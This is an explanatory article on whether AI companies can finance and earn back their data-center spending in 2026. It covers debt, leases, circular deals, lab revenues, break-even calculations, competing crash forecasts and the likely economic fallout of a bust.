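Baker's explanation is partly political. Limits on building threaten the neoclouds' whole business, but they give Amazon an excuse to spend less on an investment that may not pay off.

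Financing explains the split between companies at least as well. Going by Baker's figures, CoreWeave's shares began the week already about 49% below their price a year earlier, and Oracle's about 46% below. Investors had been worrying about both companies' debts for weeks. Oracle also filed on the Monday to raise $20 billion from new shares and bonds, and Microsoft canceled a deal to rent computing power from it.

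Debt alone doesn't explain which companies' shares rose. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Amazon, Microsoft and other tech giants close higher after Democrats' midterm sweep* that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had all been spending more cash than they brought in. Meta also planned to sell up to $95 billion of shares to pay for data centers. But these companies can stop building and still be very profitable. Politics seems to explain why prices moved on Wednesday, and financing explains which companies could withstand a slowdown. Forced selling and investors' existing anxiety probably contributed more to Thursday's rout than anything Democrats had proposed.

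### Would limits on building hurt AI companies or help them?

Limits on data centers could hurt the companies that supply them. If data centers open later, chipmakers and builders get their orders later, and their shares are priced for fast growth. Neoclouds have signed customers they can't serve without new sites. Limits would also affect AI labs. Parekh reports that by Wednesday morning OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to reset their plans for next year's capacity.

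The opposing case is that scarcity would make existing data centers more valuable. Art Hogan, a strategist at the investment bank B. Riley, argued in Reuters' *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally* (2026) that the hyperscalers would gain because nobody would overbuild and their own capital expenditure would slow. Ben Thompson extends part of this argument to neoclouds. Any site they already have permission for would be worth more, but they would find it harder to finance the next one.

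Scarcity helps data center owners only if demand for AI keeps growing, because they can charge higher rents when customers want more computing power than the industry can build. If AI revenue is lower than expected, as The Economist feared in its leader, there will be spare capacity anyway, and a moratorium won't make it valuable.

Limits on data centers could make the crash predicted by The Economist less likely in the long run. Fewer data centers would need less revenue to justify them, so the gap that worried the magazine would shrink. But in the short run, each canceled data center is a lost sale for a chipmaker. Investors seem to have understood this on Wednesday, when Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while those of its biggest customers rallied.

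## Can AI companies earn enough to pay for what they are building?

AI companies do not yet earn enough to pay for what they are building. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $118 billion a year, and every $1 trillion of AI hardware probably needs about $500 billion of yearly revenue to pay for itself. Their revenue has grown more than fivefold in a year, so the gap could close. But growth has slowed since the summer, and companies now borrow much of what they spend, so lenders may lose patience before the revenue arrives.

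### Where the money comes from

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers out of cash flow, the money their advertising, software and cloud businesses bring in after running costs, but that is no longer enough. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) puts the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $740 billion. Perkins's figure of about $1 trillion a year presumably counts more companies. In June, West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Morgan Stanley expected the big technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half of that in cash.

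Free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, is already negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. In the third quarter it was minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, and at Amazon it was minus $42.4 billion over twelve months. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion, partly because builders couldn't deliver its data centers as fast as it wanted. The bond manager Pimco estimates that capital expenditure will take about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023.

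The simplest way to fill the gap is to sell bonds. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 figure. That would be about 8% of all bonds that investment-grade companies (those with good credit ratings) will sell.

Weaker companies rely more on private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. CoreWeave raised $7.5 billion this way about two years ago from lenders including funds run by Blackstone, Magnetar and Carlyle. A Canadian pension manager also lent money, so future pensioners bear some of the risk.

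Leases are harder to follow, because a company can use them to get a data center without showing the debt on its own balance sheet. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes how Meta did this for Hyperion, a huge site in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of the venture, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80%. A company called Beignet, which exists only to finance the project, borrowed about $27 billion. Meta's rent repays the lenders.

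The leases can run to 2049, but Meta has the option to leave every four years. If it does, the site goes up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. The lenders' cushion is $1.12 of available cash for each $1 due, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), which Schmedders cites. The arrangement is safe enough while Meta is rich, but whoever issued the bond, the lenders are relying on Meta's finances.

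The last source of money is selling shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, in the largest stock-market listing ever. The day before pricing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a likely range of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, and the shares closed their first day at about $97, less than a week after The Economist predicted a crash.

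### Three totals for the debt

Commentators quote very different figures for AI debt, mostly because they count different things. The Economist's own count comes from October 2026. It appeared in India as Hindustan Times' *The AI industry’s gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026), and the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua translated it. The main totals are:

- About $850 billion, which is The Economist's figure for new borrowing between January and mid-October. It covers hyperscalers, neoclouds, chipmakers, other suppliers and the American power companies that serve them. The same group borrowed about a quarter as much in 2023.
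- Over $3 trillion, which is The Economist's figure for all the debt on those companies' balance sheets.
- Over $4 trillion, which is the Bank of England's figure for hyperscalers alone. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, explains that it adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to ordinary debt, and counts Oracle and SpaceX as hyperscalers.

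These totals overlap, so they can't be added. "$3 trillion of AI debt" is also a little misleading, because a power company's balance sheet includes loans for plants it built long before ChatGPT. The $850 billion is a better guide to what the boom costs now.

Forecasters expect the share of debt to keep rising. In late 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies. By October 2026, JPMorgan Chase was forecasting $5.5 trillion by 2030, with three quarters of it from debt. The two estimates use different methods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

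### How the money can dry up

If lenders demand a high enough interest rate, an AI company's project can stop making sense long before the company defaults. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reported in November that the safest data-center bonds were paying nearly 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year. Bank analysts thought such bonds would become much harder to sell as rates approached 8%.

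For neoclouds, that point may already have come. The Economist found that the return investors demanded on CoreWeave's five-year bonds had risen from 10% in July to 15% in October. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance of default within five years, though insurance prices overstate the real odds because sellers want a profit for bearing the risk. The ten publicly traded neoclouds together owed $100 billion, nine times their annual revenue, and only two made a profit. If they had to refinance all of that debt at 15%, the interest would be $15 billion a year, against revenue of about $11 billion.

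Raising money on the stock market was also getting harder. Shares in Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell by a third on their first day of trading, and three other companies postponed or dropped their listings within a month.

Another risk is that loans can outlast the income meant to repay them. Schmedders notes that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract that supports it. CoreWeave will have to find new customers for those two years, when its chips will be old. Microsoft supplied about two thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, so a single decision by Microsoft could eliminate much of CoreWeave's income.

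Financial trouble can also spread between projects that look unrelated. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the companies that had borrowed to build Hyperion and another Meta site in El Paso. An investor who had bought both bonds to spread the risk would still have depended on Meta as the tenant for both. Pimco's funds had put about $18 billion into debt for a Meta data center and $10 billion into debt for an Oracle one. By late October, they had cut both holdings by about half.

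The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, raises the same worry. It calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank is particularly concerned about guarantees and leases that don't appear on balance sheets, because nobody can easily tell whether the companies could meet them all at once. Those commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, though the Bank did not predict this. It noted that the autumn's market swings had done little damage elsewhere and that the British financial system had held up.

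Investors were still willing to finance the strongest companies. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thought markets were starting to distinguish between companies after a period of blind enthusiasm. Anthropic's listing looks more like a sign of that shift than of a general loss of confidence. But strong and weak companies depend on each other. Anthropic has promised to rent enormous amounts of computing power, and whoever builds it has to borrow the money.

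### A circular deal, step by step

Nvidia has promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. The figures below are invented to show how such a promise works.

1. CoreWeave orders $1 billion of chips from Nvidia and plans to rent them out for $300 million a year.
2. Nvidia promises to pay for whatever capacity CoreWeave fails to rent.
3. Lenders can see that CoreWeave will have income even if customers stay away, so they lend it $800 million. CoreWeave finds the other $200 million by selling shares, perhaps some of them to Nvidia.
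4. CoreWeave pays for the chips, and Nvidia records $1 billion of revenue.
5. If customers rent everything, their payments repay the lenders and the promise costs Nvidia nothing. If they rent only half, Nvidia pays CoreWeave $150 million a year.

After five years of half-empty data centers, Nvidia would have handed back $750 million of its $1 billion sale. But it would have reported the full $1 billion in its results years earlier.

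This is a looser form of circular financing than an outright investment, since Nvidia may never pay anything. But it has the same weakness, because Nvidia would have to pay when demand for AI is falling, which is also when it would be selling fewer chips.

Sharma describes an arrangement in which cloud companies invest in AI labs and the labs spend the money on cloud services. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, which has committed to spending about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud business, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

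Such deals are not necessarily a sign of trouble. Carmakers also lend money to their customers, and that doesn't mean demand for cars is weak. The important question is whether somebody outside the circle eventually pays, and the recent evidence favors the AI companies. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost it much more than its long-term ones. Its willingness to pay extra for capacity at short notice is good evidence that capacity is scarce, so Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave looks cheap for now.

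### What the labs earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, up nearly 50% from the previous quarter and almost triple the figure a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

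OpenAI prefers to quote annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year and includes a forecast of how much customers will use. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. Adding Anthropic's $68 billion gives the combined figure of $118 billion. Multiplying the two labs' third-quarter revenue by four gives a stricter figure of $108 billion.

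Neither total is exact. In September, The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) gave a much higher figure for OpenAI that is hard to reconcile with the later one. It also reported that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, so its current figure may be somewhat above $68 billion.

The slowdown matters more than these discrepancies. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, which is still very fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue in November was about the same as two months earlier, and 20% below what the company had hoped. Landymore attributes this largely to a disappointing response to GPT-6.2. Two months is a short time, and a better model could restart growth, but OpenAI's spending plans require revenue to keep growing with little interruption.

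OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Anthropic's was only $567 million, and it would have made a profit without a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations, which involved no cash. (Headlines about Anthropic losing $104 billion in nine months mostly reflect an accounting rule under which a rising share price makes certain notes more costly.)

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Global Rift cites an estimate that about half of this falls due by 2030, which would be more than $100 billion a year. OpenAI has signed commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year on average, and doesn't expect a profit until 2029 or 2030. In late 2026 it was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors.

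### How much revenue would be enough?

Suppose that a company buys $1 trillion of chips and servers with money that costs 8% a year, and the hardware wears out after five years. The hardware must repay the trillion, with interest, before it goes to the scrapyard. The calculation is the same as for a mortgage with equal payments:

annual earnings = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the hardware lasts. At 8% interest over five years, the hardware must earn about $250 billion a year after running costs. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, customers must pay about $500 billion a year.

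| Cost of money | Life of hardware | Needed after running costs | Revenue needed | Multiple of the two labs' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5 years | $250 billion | $500 billion | 4.2 |
| 12% | 5 years | $277 billion | $555 billion | 4.7 |
| 8% | 3 years | $390 billion | $780 billion | 6.6 |

The revenue needed depends much more on how long the hardware lasts than on the interest rate. Raising the rate from 8% to 12% adds about 11%, whereas losing two years of use adds more than 50%. Higher rates are dangerous mainly because they can stop a company from borrowing at all.

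By Perkins's figure, $1 trillion is also only about a year's spending. If companies spent that much every year for five years, they would have five batches of hardware in use at once. They would then need $2.5 trillion of revenue a year, which is the bottom of the range Perkins cites for 2030 and fits the "several trillion" in the November leader. Revenue would have to more than double every year for four years to get there from $118 billion by the end of 2030. It grew much faster than that over the past year, but doubling revenue is far easier from $20 billion than from $1 trillion.

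The example leaves out AI revenue earned by companies other than the two labs, which would make the target easier to reach. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell their own AI services, and Meta uses AI to sell more advertising. (Rent that the labs pay to cloud companies shouldn't be counted again, since it comes out of the labs' revenue.) The example also leaves out that buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. If $400 billion of the trillion went on structures that last 20 years, the amount needed after running costs would fall from $250 billion to about $190 billion.

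Other omissions make the target harder to reach. The example assumes that the hardware earns money as soon as the company pays for it, but a data center takes years to build, and each year of waiting raises the target by 8%. The example also assumes that rents stay level. If they fell by a fifth every year as better chips arrived, the hardware would have to earn about $360 billion in its first year to break even. Labs must pay for research and staff as well as computing.

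In a fuller calculation, the consultancy Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. Any such forecast depends heavily on the growth rate it assumes, and forecasters have had little success predicting AI revenue so far. But Gartner seems right to expect a shortfall, since most of the hardware now on order would lose money at today's revenue.

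### Why Sharma and Storm expect a crash

Sharma looks for four excesses in every bubble: prices are too high, too many people own the asset, companies invest too much in it, and everyone borrows too much. He finds all four in AI. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500, all of them heavily involved in AI, accounted for about half of the index's gain this year up to October. Private spending on data-center construction rose by about 50% in a year, while all other construction in America fell by 5%. He expects leases and similar hidden debts to add about $3 trillion over the next decade to what the hyperscalers owe.

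Sharma also thinks the American government's deficit, which is more than 6% of GDP, makes profits look better than they should. When a government spends more than it taxes, the extra money ends up with households, companies or foreigners, and he estimates that deficits account for over half of corporate profits. Bond investors could therefore end the boom by demanding much higher interest from governments. AI companies would then have to pay more to borrow as well, and money for expansion would run out.

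Some of this had already happened when The Economist's cover appeared. Schmedders estimates that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in stock-market value between June and mid-November, so prices were less excessive than when Sharma was writing. The argument about deficits is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on an accounting identity, which can show where profits came from in a given year but not how far they would fall if the government borrowed less. Sharma's strongest point is about debt. In January, the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but companies have borrowed several hundred billion dollars since then.

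Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, made a more sweeping case a year earlier. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, gives four reasons why the bubble must burst:

- Customers won't pay enough for AI services, and Chinese competition will push prices down while costs rise.
- Companies will have to borrow enormous sums against chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
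- Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections will prevent them from building on schedule.
- Making models larger has stopped making them much better, so they will remain too unreliable for serious work.

Storm adds that a small group of companies drives the boom by trading with one another on very optimistic forecasts of future cash.

The prediction about models now looks wrong. They have since solved open problems in mathematics and do a lot of professional programming. So far, Storm has also been wrong about customers. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the following year, and its existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year earlier. About 250 customers paid it more than $10 million a year. Companies rarely pay that much for something that doesn't work, although some may be experimenting with budgets they will later cut.

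This also weakens the argument about circular deals. Nvidia and the cloud companies can finance the supply of computing power, but they don't provide most of the money that 11,900 large business customers pay Anthropic. But Global Rift cites a Reuters report that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers, which may also have investors' money to spend.

Storm's warning about borrowing looks much better, because the borrowing did happen. Storm was also right about construction delays, as Microsoft's experience shows. But that point is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case, because companies that can't build data centers on schedule are less likely to end up with too many of them.

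How long chips last is still an open question, and the table above shows why it matters. A chip that still works after three years can be a bad investment if newer ones do the same job with far less electricity. Customers will rent old chips too while computing power is scarce, but if it became plentiful they would choose the new ones, and Storm's figure of two or three years could prove right.

### Why Munchau expects only a correction

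The columnist Wolfgang Munchau takes the opposite view in *What the AI doomsters get wrong* (2026), published five days before The Economist's cover date. He calls the 4.8% fall in the Nasdaq in election week "a correction, not a crash", and points out that the index was still well above its level five years earlier. He doubts that Democrats will cripple the industry, because Chinese AI companies are close behind the American ones and no government would want to hand them the lead.

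Munchau also says he built a media app in one night, by having ChatGPT write detailed instructions and Claude carry them out, and that it would otherwise have cost him a fortune. One app is weak evidence, but it is consistent with how Anthropic's customers are spending their budgets.

The remark about the Nasdaq was soon out of date, because Huang resigned three days later and AI shares fell again. The argument about China is more durable. Rivalry with China does make a political end to the boom less likely, but it is much less comforting for shareholders. A government that wants America to stay ahead has good reason to keep data centers running, but it doesn't need their owners to make money. Competition from Chinese companies also makes it hard for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge more, as well as for Washington to hold back AI.

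The app raises a similar problem. If Munchau saved a fortune with it, most of the value went to Munchau, and only a small part can have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How AI could succeed while its investors lose

In an article that the Hindustan Times ran in India as *How the AI Boom Ends* (2026), a Wall Street columnist forecasts that demand for AI will hold up while prices fall "by factors of 10". If the price of a task drops by 90%, customers must use ten times as much AI to keep revenue level. For revenue to grow from $118 billion to $500 billion, they would have to use about 42 times as much. Even if AI were used in almost every office in the world and did 20 times as much work as today, revenue would still be less than half of the $500 billion.

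Competition could bring this about because models are fairly easy to replace. A company that uses one lab's model through software can often switch to another's in days, so a lab that keeps its prices high risks losing customers to a cheaper rival. Each lab also has a reason to cut prices first, because once it has paid for its chips, running them for almost any price above the cost of electricity is better than leaving them idle.

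Price cuts have done only modest damage so far. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced growth by about a tenth. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge, fell from 19% to 15%, mostly because of expensive short-term computing. OpenAI cut prices aggressively, and its revenue rose by half in one quarter, then stalled in the next.

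Falling costs would partly protect the labs. If newer chips can answer a question for a tenth of the cost, a lab can charge a tenth as much and keep its margin. But the owner of the old chips still has to repay what they cost, and a lab with long contracts still has to pay the agreed price. Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the computing commitments listed in its September draft prospectus. Those contracts save it money now because renting at short notice costs much more. If computing power became cheap, Anthropic would be paying 2026 prices while newer competitors paid less.

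Britain's railway mania and the telecoms boom of the 1990s ruined many of their investors, as Global Rift points out, even though the networks proved useful. Passengers and shippers gained from the railways, and internet companies later gained by renting cheap fiber. In AI, the equivalent beneficiaries would be businesses that use the models without having financed them. Hyperscalers would lose money on data centers but save money on their own programming and customer service.

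Prices may not fall that far. Customers pay a premium for the best model when mistakes are expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have so far stayed ahead of cheaper Chinese rivals. If only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, they may compete less fiercely than airlines do. The current shortage of computing power also keeps prices up, and political limits on data centers could prolong it. Global Rift predicts that the hardest period will be 2027 and 2028, when the costs of worn-out hardware, the need to refinance debts and the labs' computing contracts all become pressing at once.

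## What would a crash do to the economy and to AI development?

A crash would probably slow the American economy sharply without causing another financial crisis like that of 2008. Economists' estimates range from a loss of half a percentage point from one year's growth to a recession followed by years of high unemployment. Much depends on how far share prices fall and whether lenders panic. Existing AI services would keep running, since companies wouldn't switch off chips that still earn money. But new data centers would open later, and some companies that rely on investors' money would fail or be bought.

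### How falling shares reach the economy

Falling AI shares can hurt the wider economy in three ways: households that feel poorer spend less, companies stop building, and lenders who lose money on AI lend less to everyone else.

The largest effect would probably be on household spending. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), a Banque de France study from June, attributes about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices. It assumes that households spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of shares they own. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn considers a $3 trillion fall in stock-market wealth. At 2.7 cents per dollar, spending would drop by about $80 billion, or 0.25% of GDP, but Chinn expects the economy to keep growing.

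A fall on the scale of the dotcom bust would be much worse. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2025 that it would cost American households more than $20 trillion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. At the same 2.7 cents per dollar lost, spending would fall by $540 billion, or 1.6% of GDP. The Economist also arrived at 1.6%, using a different rule of thumb, and judged this enough to cause a recession. Its article, republished by The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand*, probably dates from late 2025. These figures are rough, partly because people may react differently to losses than to gains.

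Building data centers matters less to the economy than its size suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November 2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to estimate that construction and equipment for data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom brought the total to about 0.6%.

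The first figure is small because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so a $1 million server from Taiwan adds $1 million to investment but is then subtracted as an import, leaving GDP unchanged. Furman estimates that spending on data centers is 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend and assumes that 75% of the extra spending went abroad. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American builders and manufacturers. If the building stopped, Taiwanese or Korean companies would lose most of the sales.

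Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, is much more alarmed. He says America would "basically be in a recession" without data centers, and that by late 2025 AI investment was driving nearly all of the country's growth. But that comparison probably counts the spending without subtracting all the imports, and it ignores what would have happened without the boom. Furman's model accounts for the higher interest rates that come with a boom, which hold back other investment, such as housing. Over the past year, construction of factories fell by 22% and of offices by 13%. Some of that might return if data centers stopped competing for money and workers, though it would take time.

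Losses to lenders are the hardest part to estimate. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 10 November that complex financing made it hard to judge who was exposed to whom, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The ten listed neoclouds owe about $100 billion. If all of them defaulted and lenders recovered half, the loss would be $50 billion, far less than $3 trillion of lost share value. But a dollar lost by a lender usually does more harm than one lost by a shareholder, because a lender short of capital also turns away healthy borrowers. AI companies and their suppliers have also borrowed far more than the neoclouds alone.

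The best estimate that includes credit comes from Bloomberg Economics, which modeled a crash in June 2026. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) described the results in *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026). The model assumes that the S&P 500 falls by 20%, companies pay more to borrow, uncertainty rises and data-center construction pauses. American growth in 2027 would be 1.5 percentage points lower than the roughly 2% otherwise expected, with two consecutive quarters of contraction. Defaults would rise, but the financial system would withstand them.

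### How bad economists think it would be

Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (25 November 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report, which concluded that the economy would take "a painful hit" but that economists and business leaders disagreed about its size.

Furman is among the optimists. In his model, if building ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Preston Caldwell of the research firm Morningstar also thinks a recession is unlikely. He argues in *Could an AI Spending Crunch Cause a Recession?* (2026) that the Federal Reserve should be able to offset the shock, and that any recession would be milder than the one after the dotcom bust.

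The consultancy Capital Economics expects slower growth but no recession if demand for AI services stays firm. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) gives two of its reasons: data centers take a long time to build, so spending can't stop suddenly, and technology companies haven't hired many people they could now lay off.

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, is much gloomier. In *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026), he writes that a burst AI bubble would "almost surely" cause a recession, probably a worse one than followed the 1990s boom. He bases this on past bubbles, after which unemployment tended to stay high for years. Strategists at Barclays think the economy's other supports, such as strong consumers and healthy company results, would be "irrelevant" if the AI trade unwound, according to MarketWatch's *If the AI trade unwinds*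 (2026). The forecasting firm Oxford Economics sees a "deep and painful" recession ahead, Pringle (2026) reports in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*.

This disagreement is partly about what kind of crash to assume. Bloomberg's estimate of the first-year damage is three times Furman's, and the most obvious difference between their models is that Bloomberg's adds fear and more expensive credit. The models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a panic would do more harm than the drop in construction.

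Economists also disagree about how much governments could help. In Bloomberg's model, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates three or four times. Krugman expects the response to be inadequate, and Gopinath worries about high government debt and political pressure on the Fed. Inflation is still above the Fed's target, though a crash would bring it down. Near-zero growth for a year seems a reasonable guess if the S&P 500 falls by 20%. If it falls by half, as it did after 2000, a recession is more likely than not.

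### Who would suffer outside America

Taiwan and South Korea are exposed because they supply the imports that protect American GDP. In Bloomberg's scenario, Taiwan would lose about 4% of its GDP and South Korea more than 2%. The world would lose 1.3%, or about $1.6 trillion, in the first year.

Europe's exposure is mostly financial. On 17 August, economists at the European Central Bank published *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) on the bank's blog. They argue that share prices are likely to fall even if investors have been perfectly rational. They were giving their own views, not the bank's.

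Their argument draws on earlier research about technological revolutions. When a technology is new, investors will pay a lot for a small chance of enormous profits, and they can spread the risk by owning other things. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, its failure would reduce the value of everything they own, so they demand a higher return for the risk and pay less for the same expected profits. Prices can therefore fall while the technology is succeeding, unless profits grow fast enough to compensate. This is a good reason to expect a fall at some point, but it doesn't show when, and the economists add that prices could first go much higher.

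Andersson and colleagues found that households in the euro area had about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds, and that many may not realize it. If those shares fell by 40%, households would lose €176 billion. Even if Europeans responded to losses by cutting their spending as much as Americans do, spending would fall by less than €5 billion, which is trivial for an economy of that size. The greater danger is that withdrawals could force funds to sell other assets too. Andersson and colleagues also think governments and central banks have much less room to limit the damage than they had after the dotcom bust.

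### Railways, dotcoms and chips that wear out

Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom are the usual comparisons. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) gives the falls in share prices for the dotcom boom.

| | Railway mania | Dotcom boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far prices fell | Railway shares by about two thirds, 1845 to 1850 | Nasdaq by almost 80%, S&P 500 by 50% | Chipmakers' shares by nearly 40% by mid-November 2026 |
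| Who had borrowed | Shareholders, who paid a deposit and owed the rest in installments | Mainly the telecoms companies that laid fiber; most internet start-ups sold shares | Neoclouds, Oracle and developers, and increasingly the hyperscalers |
| What remained | A national rail network | Fiber-optic cable that lasted for decades | Buildings, power lines and chips with a few years of use left |

Who borrows affects how long a bust harms the economy. Railway shareholders had to keep paying installments on their shares after prices had fallen, which left them less to spend on other things. After 2000 many telecoms companies went bankrupt, but the banks survived and the recession was mild. The AI boom looks more like the telecoms half of the dotcom boom, because companies with expensive equipment have borrowed against revenue that may arrive late.

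The AI boom is also bigger than the railroad and telecoms booms. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* cites Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.6% of American GDP a year, a larger share than either of them took.

The comparison with fiber fails because chips have shorter useful lives. If demand took four years to recover, fiber built to last 20 years would still have 16 years of use left, but a chip with a useful life of five years would have only one. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers the way cheap fiber did, because the technology giants could easily afford the latest ones.

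Power equipment lasts longer, but some of it might not be useful after a crash. American utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, partly for data centers. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances, and that other customers might use the power plants. Much of the equipment beside an abandoned data center would probably be unnecessary, and households could pay for it through their electricity bills.

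These comparisons omit one lasting asset, the models that companies have already trained. Those models don't wear out, and copying them costs almost nothing. They go out of date, but a bankrupt lab's best model would still be valuable to whoever bought it.

### What would happen to AI itself

A crash would hurt OpenAI more than Google. If OpenAI's latest quarterly loss were all cash, the $20 billion it was struggling to raise would last less than five months. Without new investors, OpenAI would have to charge more, train fewer models or sell itself to a richer company.

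Anthropic is safer because it almost breaks even and has the $81.3 billion from its listing. But its computing contracts may cost at least $32 billion a year more than its current revenue. The listing money would cover that gap for about two and a half years, not counting salaries and other costs. Anthropic can survive a long time without new investors, but only if its revenue keeps growing.

Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for research out of advertising and software profits. Their shares fell heavily in mid-November, and Baker (2026) admitted in *The AI Bubble* that this undermined his earlier argument that they would gain from an excuse to build less. But a profitable company can still do research when its share price falls. Oracle, however, has no other business large enough to support its building plans. A crash would therefore probably concentrate more of AI development in a few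 companies that were already rich.

Most existing chips would keep running. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, its creditors would take over the chips and rent them out at any price above the cost of the electricity they use. Computing might become cheaper for start-ups and universities.

Companies could, however, cancel orders for planned chips. Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power and plans to add 100 more next year. If companies cancel half of their orders, capacity still grows to 150, so AI labs have more than today but a quarter less than they expected. Most of the data centers due in 2027 are already under way, so the shortfall would appear mostly from 2028. Capital Economics similarly expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

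China's experience shows that share prices and the use of AI can move in opposite directions. Its index of AI and technology shares had fallen by 40% by early November, while Chinese models were gaining a larger share of the world market. But the companies in the index were worth only $1.2 trillion before the fall, against more than $25 trillion for AI-related companies in total, so a crash in America would be a much larger shock.

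A recession could speed up AI adoption. Rosalsky (2026), in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, cites research on past recessions suggesting that downturns can accelerate automation. Workers could then lose jobs to the recession and to AI at the same time. AI labs might gain customers as a result, though companies short of money also cut their software budgets.

### Is it better for the bubble to deflate now?

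Baker thinks a crash is better sooner than later, because the losses grow with the bubble. He would have preferred one a year earlier. A Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) held a milder version of this view, calling limits on spending "healthy for the durability of the AI boom".

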